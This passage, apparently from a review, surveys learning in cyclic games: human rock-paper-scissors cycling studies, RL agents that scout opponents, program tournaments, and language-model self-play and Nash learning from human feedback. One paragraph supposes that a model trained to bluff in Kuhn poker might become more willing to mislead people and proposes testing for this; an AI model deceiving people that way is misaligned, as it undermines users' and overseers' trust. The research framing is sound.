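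Wang, Xu and Zhou built a model in which players react to a win, a tie or a loss with fixed probabilities. With the probabilities they had measured, the model cycled about as fast as the students did. For groups in which a win earned 4 points, it predicted 0.030 laps per round, and the students averaged 0.031. A model in which each player's next move depended only on that player's last move predicted almost no cycling. The researchers measured the reactions and the cycles in the same sessions, so this wasn't a test on new data, but they didn't adjust the model to fit the cycles.

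Play in the model also cycles without anyone aiming for the right counter. Players who switch can choose between the other two moves at random, as long as winners repeat their moves more often than losers do. When rock is common, paper players mostly win and stay with paper, while scissors players mostly lose and switch, so paper becomes more common relative to scissors.

Different rules can also produce similar cycles. Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, explained the cycles in twelve groups with a model of noisy learners who respond to the mix of moves in the whole group. The 2014 model uses only each player's own last result. That seems more realistic for students who saw one opponent per round, but it also means that they were hardly reading any particular opponent, because pairings were random each round and the person they had just lost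 to was usually not the next one they met.

These experiments also don't show whether the students learned their reactions while playing. The students may already have had the habit of repeating winning moves. *The Rock--Paper--Scissors Game* (2019), a review of this work, says the research still lacks an account of how the probabilities change with experience.

It isn't clear that their reactions earned them much, either. Wang, Xu and Zhou calculated that if wins were very valuable, a group using the best fixed probabilities could earn about 10% more than with the equal mixture. But this gain comes from fewer ties, not from outguessing opponents. In one of the best examples, players almost always repeated their move after a win or a loss, which an observant opponent could easily exploit. The students' actual gains over the equal mixture were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

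### Cycles when nobody has to wait for a turn

*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) gave players much more information. The experiment had 11 sessions, each with eight students from two American universities, who played 25 periods of three minutes. Each player's screen showed a triangle of every possible mixture of the three moves, coloured by what each mixture would currently earn against the group. Players chose a strategy by clicking on the triangle, so they could find a good reply without working out what the others were doing.

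The games all had the same equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. Learners should spiral in to this mixture in the "stable" game and settle into a lasting cycle around it in the "unstable" game. In some periods, players could change their strategy at any time, and the change took effect either instantly or gradually. In others, they all chose at the same time in each of 20 nine-second rounds.

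To detect cycles, the researchers counted how often the group's average strategy crossed a line between the equilibrium and the edge of the triangle. They then calculated an index that is 1 if all the crossings are in the predicted direction and 0 if they are equally divided:

| How players chose | Stable game | Unstable game |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, with gradual changes | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Continuously, with instant changes | 0.64 | 0.89 |
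| In rounds, with mixtures allowed | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| In rounds, with single moves only | −0.04 | 0.68 |

Players cycled consistently in continuous time, even in the stable game. The cycles in that game usually shrank with practice, but the group's strategy stayed about 0.1 away from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjust in steps too large for the cycles to die out. Large learning steps cause the same problem in theory.

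In a second unstable game, the order of the three moves was reversed, and the cycles reversed too, with an index of −0.94. This is good evidence that the players were following the rewards, because a habit of moving around the triangle in one direction would not have reversed.

Failing to settle didn't cost the players anything in the unstable games. They averaged between 48.8 and 50.7 points, compared with 48 at equilibrium.

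Cason and colleagues found no significant cycles in the stable game when it was played in rounds, but *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) attributes this result to two mathematical mistakes in the counting method and finds significant cycles in all the games played in rounds. The short periods may also have made cycles hard to see. At the speed of the groups in Zhejiang, 20 rounds would cover only about half a cycle.

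Together, the two experiments show that people keep responding to a changing population for as long as they are observed, whether or not they are shown the best reply. The experiments don't show that people learn to recognise individual opponents, because participants never faced the same opponent for long.

### Scouting before committing

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player can only guess the opponent's next move from earlier ones. *Options as responses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces a video game, Running With Scissors, in which an agent can scout its opponent. Two players move around a grid of 13 by 21 squares and collect rocks, papers and scissors. Each sees only a 4-by-4 area. When one player tags the other, the game compares their collections, and a player with mostly paper beats one with mostly rock.

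As *DeepMind Lab2D* (2020) explains, each extra item of one type commits a player further to the pure strategy for that type. Taking items also leaves gaps on the grid that the opponent can find. A good player can therefore scout first, work out what the opponent is collecting, and then collect the items that counter it.

Vezhnevets and colleagues compared standard neural networks with memory to a new design called OPRE. An OPRE agent has 16 "options", or ways of behaving, such as collecting paper or watching the opponent. A separate part of the network estimates the opponent's situation and chooses among the options. During training, this part also learns from what the opponent saw, but during play it has only the agent's own view.

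Separating the choice of strategy from its execution helps because an agent can lose through a fault in either. An agent that collects rocks efficiently and loses to a paper-player chose the wrong strategy but carried it out well. Training a standard network on this loss may damage its ability to collect rocks, which it will need when it meets a scissors-player. Vezhnevets and colleagues expected such networks to keep cycling between strategies. OPRE's training can correct the choice without changing the skill.

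The test opponents included specialists that had learned to collect a single resource. All the designs learned to beat these specialists when trained against them directly. In one recorded game against a rock-collector, an OPRE agent crossed the grid, looked at the area with the rocks, abruptly switched to different options, collected paper and tagged its opponent.

The agents then faced specialists they had never met, after each had trained only with five others of its own design. The standard networks did barely better than chance, while the OPRE agents still won most of the confrontations they would have won with direct training. They won by smaller margins, though, because they collected a more mixed set of items. Vezhnevets and colleagues think the agents learned this caution from playing opponents as good as themselves.

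Even when the researchers also trained a standard network to predict the opponent's collection, it still did much worse than OPRE against unfamiliar specialists. A version of OPRE that was trained more directly towards high rewards did better against opponents it had trained with but worse against new ones.

All these agents had trained in a non-transitive game, but only some learned a response that worked against unfamiliar opponents. So training with a reversing reward doesn't reliably produce agents that read their opponents. The network's design mattered a great deal here, and the range of opponents can matter too. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that training a language model against a single opponent often narrowed its strategies, while training it against many led it to adapt to each.

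A player that scouts its opponent successfully can still be fooled. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), a set of tests for trained agents, includes a larger version of this game with "gullible" bots. These bots watch what their partners collect and try to counter it, which makes them vulnerable to feints. A player could, for example, collect rock in view of a bot, wait for the bot to stock up on paper, and then collect scissors.

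### Readers that beat one another

Programs that play ordinary rock-paper-scissors can also read an opponent from its past moves, using several competing methods. Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested learning agents against 43 programs from earlier tournaments. Several kinds of agent learned good counter-strategies and coped well with new opponents, but they lost to the best programs.

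*Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of a tournament with 54 agents, three of each of 18 kinds. In each run, every agent played every other in matches of 500 rounds. Small recurrent networks, which pass information from one round to the next, took the top three places. They predict the opponent's next move from the last 16 rounds and adjust their weights after every round. The best gained an average of about 0.2 points per round, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss.

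The agents' ranking depended on which opponents were in the pool. Among 19 agents used for tuning, an actor-critic learner came first, although the three agents of this kind had finished only seventh to ninth in the large tournament. The rankings of the 18 kinds of agent in the two pools had a correlation of 0.65. Deng and colleagues conclude that the recurrent networks did well in the large pool mainly by exploiting predictable opponents. But one of these networks also came first in a pool of nine agents that excluded the most exploitable ones, so it didn't depend entirely on easy wins.

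The ways of reading an opponent can themselves form a rock-paper-scissors game. In the pool of 19, three of the agents worked like this:

- A "counter" tracked how often the opponent had played each move and played the best reply.
- A "resetter" did the same, but discounted its old records when the opponent seemed to have changed.
- A "sequence reader" predicted the opponent's next move from its previous one.

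The counter beat the resetter, the resetter beat the sequence reader, and the sequence reader beat the counter. According to Deng and colleagues, the narrowest of these wins averaged 37 points per match. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if both agents had played unpredictably, their average score over ten matches would typically have been within about 6 points of zero.

Deng and colleagues counted 177 three-way cycles in this pool, but they included every win, however narrow. Deciding each pairing by coin toss would produce about 204 cycles on average.

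A random player can't exploit anybody, and its score in this pool was close to zero. But when the researchers used the results in an evolutionary model in which agents replace one another, it had the largest long-run share, at 11.2%, followed by the actor-critic learner at 9.9%. Deng and colleagues explain that agents that avoid heavy losses may survive better when there are many cycles.

Experience with earlier opponents helped some agent designs but not others. In a pool of eight agents, a recurrent network that kept its weights from a previous tournament scored 1,571 points, while the same design starting from scratch scored 372. But the eight agents used only four designs, so this doesn't show that experience helps against unfamiliar kinds of opponent. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, scored about −2,500 with or without earlier training. They updated their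 weights only once every 64 rounds, or seven times in a match, which may have been too slow to follow an opponent.

### More memory, less stability

An agent needs some memory to read an opponent, but two learners with memory can end up further from equilibrium than two without it. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023) studied this using matching pennies in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*.

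Each player remembers the last round, which has four possible outcomes. A strategy is therefore four probabilities of playing heads, one for each outcome. For instance, someone who repeats heads after winning with it and otherwise tosses a coin plays heads with probability 1 after one outcome and ½ after the other three.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the only equilibrium is for both players to ignore their memory of earlier rounds and play heads half the time after every outcome. An opponent can exploit any other strategy. The proof covers zero-sum games with two moves per player in which neither player has a single best move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, memory allows new equilibria based on rules such as tit-for-tat.

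The researchers then let both players learn by the replicator equation, extended to strategies with memory. At first, each of the four probabilities circles the equilibrium, much as a single probability does in learners without memory. But the four affect one another, because changing what a player does after one outcome also changes how often the other outcomes occur. These effects are tiny near the equilibrium, but they add up, and the learners drift away from it.

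Eventually the learners spend long periods with some of their probabilities close to 0 or 1. Their path is also very sensitive to the starting point, so two pairs of learners that begin almost identically can later behave quite differently. The simulations included rock-paper-scissors, where each player needs a separate set of probabilities for each of nine possible outcomes.

A learner near the edge has a nearly definite rule, such as "after two heads, play tails", which a new opponent could exploit. But if both players kept learning, the rule would change again. These learners keep the ability to respond to the last round, but the response itself can be as temporary as a preference for rock.

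## What do language models acquire from opposed rewards and cyclic preferences?

The language model that wrote Core War programs stayed the same while the programs evolved. In other experiments, training changes the language model's own weights, and the rewards can conflict in two ways. A model can play both sides of a game, so every win in one role is a loss in the other. Or people's preferences among its answers can form a cycle, so the best answer depends on which answers the model currently gives.

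### One model in both seats

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simple version with three cards), and a simple negotiation over resources. The same weights produced both players' moves, and the prompt told the model which player it was. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The winner got a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both got 0 for a draw.

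The two rewards always add up to zero, so training can't work by raising their total. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up project, explains how training can work instead. The update treats each player in turn as the learner and the other as part of the environment. It then makes the winner's responses more likely and the loser's less likely. These two changes needn't cancel out, because the players faced different positions and had different prompts. The model can therefore learn one way to play when it moves first and another when it moves second.

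In many games, though, one role has an advantage. Suppose the first player wins 80% of games and loses the rest, for an average reward of 0.6. The second player then averages −0.6. If every win counted as 1, training would strengthen most of the first player's responses, including poor ones that happened to come in a winning game. This evens out over enough games, but it makes each update noisier. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average, or baseline, for each role in each game, and subtract it from the reward:

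| | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | −1 − 0.6 = −1.6 |
| Second player | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 |

An unexpected win by the second player now counts four times as much as an expected win by the first. A single baseline for both roles would make no difference, since it would always be zero.

Without the separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it replied with little more than a move such as "bet". The collapse came between the 100th and 200th training steps, depending on the measure. Scores on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates, so it was a failure in how training processed the opposed rewards, and a better baseline could fix it. With separate baselines, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

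### What carries over from the games

Training on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The training included no problems from those tests. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, while imitating 25,000 games won by a larger model raised it to 39.7%.

Models with more prior training gained less. An instruction-following version of Llama gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Some of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from a skill that other kinds of training would also have brought out.

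Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Its win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. The self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as exploitation of a static opponent, and the steady win rate in self-play as continued learning. The reasoning scores are better evidence for this than the win rates, because a model that is learning to play well should also beat a fixed opponent more often, and a model that is cycling through the same strategies can keep beating its recent versions.

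Some of what the models learned stayed in the game they had played. The table gives their win rates against a stronger fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash:

| Training | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 56.6% | 24.4% | 30.5% |
| Kuhn poker only | 31.0% | 48.5% | 28.7% |
| Negotiation only | 27.7% | 16.8% | 39.1% |
| All three games | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% |

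Each specialist did much better in its own game than the other two specialists did. The model got worse at poker after training on negotiation. A player choosing moves at random would have won 31.3% of the poker games. But every specialist improved at negotiation, so some of what they learned carried over between games.

To find out what their model had acquired, Liu and colleagues had another language model classify its reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions. The lower rate in mathematics may be sensible, because many mathematics problems don't call for an expected value. The counts don't prove that a habit from the games caused the better test scores.

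A win-or-loss reward can't tell these kinds of reasoning apart. A poker player can win by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the possible cards and calculating the value of each bet, and the reward is the same. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour the second kind. They had GPT-4 score each game's reasoning for how well it would transfer to other problems (from 0 to 1) and for how well it developed over the game (from −1 to 1). The training signal became:

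game reward after subtracting the baseline × transfer score + 0.2 × development score

A win with an adjusted reward of 1 counts for 0 if it shows no transferable reasoning and no development, and for 1.2 if it earns the highest scores. Oddly, the formula penalizes a loss more when the model reasoned well than when it reasoned badly. A loss with an adjusted reward of −1 counts for −0.8 if the reasoning earned the highest scores, but for 0 if it was useless elsewhere.

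On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, Feng and colleagues' model scored 60%, compared with 50% for the untrained model and 45% for their own run of SPIRAL. This appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that SPIRAL raised the score on the same test from 42.4% to 61.6%. But AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the drop from 50% to 45% is a difference of two problems, and Liu and colleagues averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. Five human experts also rated how abstract the reasoning was in 50 games. On a scale of 1 to 5, the untrained model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and Feng and colleagues' model 4.06. SPIRAL's training on wins and losses alone had apparently made the model's reasoning somewhat more general.

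Li and colleagues asked whether more games would help. A language model wrote 26 new ones, which brought the total to 29 families with 336 variants. A separate model then programmed each game from its written rules, and Li and colleagues rejected the game if the two versions disagreed. In training, Qwen3-4B-Base first imitated a larger model that had played these games against itself, and then played against a copy of itself.

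With hundreds of variants, a running average for each role in each variant is often out of date. Li and colleagues replaced it with a baseline that combines the average result of the other plays of the same game in the current batch with a prediction based on the game's rules and size. If the other four plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, the baseline would be 0.3.

Across 13 reasoning tests, imitation raised the average from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play then raised it to 64.9%. Opposed rewards contributed only 2.4 points of the 19.4-point gain. With a baseline like SPIRAL's, they contributed 0.2 points. When Li and colleagues removed the imitated reasoning and left only the moves, the average fell to 28.8%, well below the original 45.5%.

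Imitation helped most with the skills that the games exercise. Scores rose by 28.5 points in logical deduction and 18.9 in spatial reasoning and keeping track of objects, but by 13.2 in mathematics and 6.7 in general knowledge. With the same number of recorded games, using 23 families of games instead of four raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. Mistral-Nemo, however, learned more from ordinary reasoning problems (53.7%) than from games (47.9%).

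All these tests measure skill. A model that has learned to bluff in Kuhn poker might bluff only in poker, or it might have become more willing to mislead people in general. Researchers could not tell which from its mathematics score, nor could they tell whether it had come to value winning. To find out, they would have to test the trained model in situations where it could deceive or compete but had not been instructed to.

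### When preferences form a cycle

Developers also train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

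Like an Elo rating, a single score can't represent a cycle. Yet Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are perfectly consistent. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three answers like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
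| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Two groups out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Suppose the language model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. When people compare C with an answer drawn from this mix, C wins 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 55% of the time. If the model instead gives A 30% of the time and B 60%, C wins only 45% of the time, even though people's preferences and C's own share are the same. In general, C's win rate is one half plus a sixth of the gap between A's share and B's, which is the formula for rock's payoff on a different scale.

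Fitting a reward model obscures this reversal at first. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no limits on the scores it can assign, a standard reward model ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen comparison answer. C therefore scores highest when the comparisons come from the first mix, and A when they come from the second.

A language model trained hard on the first set of scores would end up always giving C. Training would keep it there as long as the scores didn't change, even though people prefer B to C two times out of three. If developers then collected new comparisons, mostly involving C, the new reward model would put B on top, and the next round of training would push the language model towards B. Repeating the process would move it to A and then back to C. So the same preferences can produce a fixed habit or a cycle, depending on whether developers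 update the reward model.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a game between two language models. Munos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, according to Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. Both models answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. The goal is a model whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible.

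The three-group example has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors, so the target is again the equal mixture. A model that always gives A wins only a third of comparisons against a rival that always gives C, while a model that gives each answer equally often wins half against every rival.

If one answer beats all the others, the target is that answer alone. *BEYOND RLHF AND NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that this happens even when the margin is tiny. If slightly more than half of people prefer the first of two answers, both Nash learning and RLHF aim to give it every time, unless a penalty keeps the trained model near the original. A small change in opinion would switch the target to the second answer.

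The mixture also does not match people's first choices when there is a cycle. Suppose the three groups above make up 40%, 20% and 40% of the population. A now beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium gives A 20%, B 20% and C 60%. A is the first choice of 40% of people but gets only 20%, because the mixture depends on how the answers fare against each other. Someone who saw the model give C most of the time might suppose that most people like C best, but only 40% do, the same share as for A.

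Kim and colleagues propose a method that keeps each answer's share closer to the proportion of people who like it best. The method can't match those proportions exactly, because pairwise comparisons don't reveal them. If half of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair is tied. The same ties occur if people are equally divided among all six possible rankings. But B is nobody's first choice in the first case, and it is the first choice of a third of people in the second.

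### What the penalty for moving away adds

In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference, as Savcı did with board games. The reference is usually the model before preference training. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the game can have many equilibria without the penalty but has exactly one with it, in which both players use the same policy.

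The penalty also changes the equilibrium. If the reference model in the example with three equal groups gives A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a penalty weight of 0.1 produces an equilibrium of about 60%, 17% and 22%. With a weight of 0.01, the equilibrium is about 36%, 30% and 34%, close to the equal mixture. A strong preference for A in the trained model could therefore come from the reference model rather than from people's judgements. It would still count as a disposition in the freezing test.

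A developer could work out the equilibrium directly if there were only three answers, but a language model can produce an enormous number. Halpern and colleagues explain that training instead approaches the equilibrium by self-play, in which the model's answers compete against those of its recent versions. Self-play can cycle as it does in rock-paper-scissors, so that the last version keeps changing even though the average of all the versions settles. Keeping an average of many large language models would take a lot of storage and computing power, so developers want the last version to be good.

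### Getting the last model to settle

Chen and colleagues proved that a method called optimistic multiplicative weights can do this without the penalty. Each round has two steps:

1. Starting from its current policy, the learner takes a trial step, on the assumption that the opponent will play as it did in the previous round.
2. It works out how each answer would do against this trial policy, returns to where it started, and takes its real step using those results.

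The learner is thus responding to where the population is about to be. In the rock-paper-scissors population of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the product of the three shares is 0.0300. An ordinary step multiplies each share by e raised to 0.4 times its payoff and rescales, which gives 48%, 34% and 18%. The product falls to 0.0297, so the population has moved outward. If the learner treats that step as only a trial, it returns to the original shares and updates them using the payoffs from the trial population. This real step gives 47%, 34% and 19%, and the product rises to 0.0303, so the population has moved inward.

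In Chen and colleagues' own test with a cycle of three answers, the learner started out giving one of them almost every time. It swung back and forth for a while, then settled steadily. After this first phase, each halving of the remaining error takes a fixed number of extra rounds. With the earlier methods that also settle, each halving doubles or quadruples the total number of rounds.

The proof requires an equilibrium in which every answer has some probability. That holds for rock-paper-scissors, but it would fail for a language model if even one nonsensical answer lost to every sensible one. The bound on the length of the first phase also gets much larger when some answers have very low probability at the equilibrium, as some must if there are millions of answers. So the result shows that circling is avoidable in principle, but gives less information about how long a real language model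 would take.

It also assumes that the learner is given the rate at which each answer beats every other. In practice, developers pay for comparisons, and the model's current policy determines which answers they see. Nan and colleagues found that a standard version of Nash learning can then fail for a very long time. They constructed a game in which the reference model hardly ever produces an answer that would reveal the learner's weakness. With a penalty weight of 0.01, their bound implies that even after nine billion samples, there is at least an even chance that the learner is still far from equilibrium.

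Such a learner could appear to have settled only because the answer that beats it had never come up. KataGo's weakness to ring attacks lasted for a similar reason. Nan and colleagues address this by training a second policy to search for answers that expose poorly explored parts of the game. The number of samples needed then no longer grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. A practical version outperformed the other methods they tested with an eight-billion-weight Llama model.

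### How often do preferences really cycle?

The need for all this depends on how common cyclic preferences are, and there is little evidence on that. Chen and colleagues cite a 1954 study showing that a group's preferences can be cyclic, but the study doesn't measure how often this happens when people compare a language model's answers.

In a more recent test, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Back to Blackwell*) generated several answers to each of 100 prompts and had a language model compare every pair. Cycles were frequent when each prompt had enough answers. They were less frequent, but still present, when the judge considered one checklist item at a time. This fits the two causes the paper describes. A judge can be inconsistent about a single quality, or it can weigh several qualities differently from one comparison to the next.

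"Frequent" here refers to the share of prompts with at least one cycle, and that share grows quickly with the number of answers. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three. If only 2% of these sets were cyclic, each independently of the others, about 91% of prompts would still have a cycle. A cycle among the worst answers hardly matters if one answer beats all the rest, so Zhang and colleagues separately counted prompts with no overall winner, and found some.

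If cycles were a large part of preferences, a reward model that could represent them should predict choices much better than one that couldn't. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* built such a model by adding a cyclic term to the usual difference between two scores. The version built on Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, scored 1.23 percentage points higher than its baselines, including a plain reward model, on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. The gain is modest, but the test mostly measures whether a model can identify good answers, so it may contain few cycles for the extra term to capture.

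Simpler reward models have worked well in practice, as Nan and colleagues acknowledge. They need to score each answer only once, whereas a model that takes answers in pairs has to compare each answer with all the others. If preferences fit a single scale, the highest-scoring answer also beats every other answer, and Nash learning offers no advantage. Even when they don't, Halpern and colleagues note that reward models tend to favour compromises that few people strongly dislike, which may be what a developer wants.

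The argument for Nash learning is stronger in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues measure how much average satisfaction a method can lose because it sees only people's choices and not how much they care. When people choose very consistently, Nash learning's worst loss is as small as any method can achieve with one comparison per person, and a standard reward model's worst loss is at least about twice as large. Both figures leave out the penalty, and neither indicates the typical loss.

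Zhang and colleagues' training results suggest that the gains from choosing a difficult opponent are modest. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on checklist judgements and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests. Combining the checklist into one score left the model at 42.5%, almost exactly where it started. Their own method, which trains against the most challenging opponent near the reference model, reached 49.2%, but using the reference model as a fixed opponent still reached 47.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from how they used the checklist and did not require an opponent that adapted to the learner.
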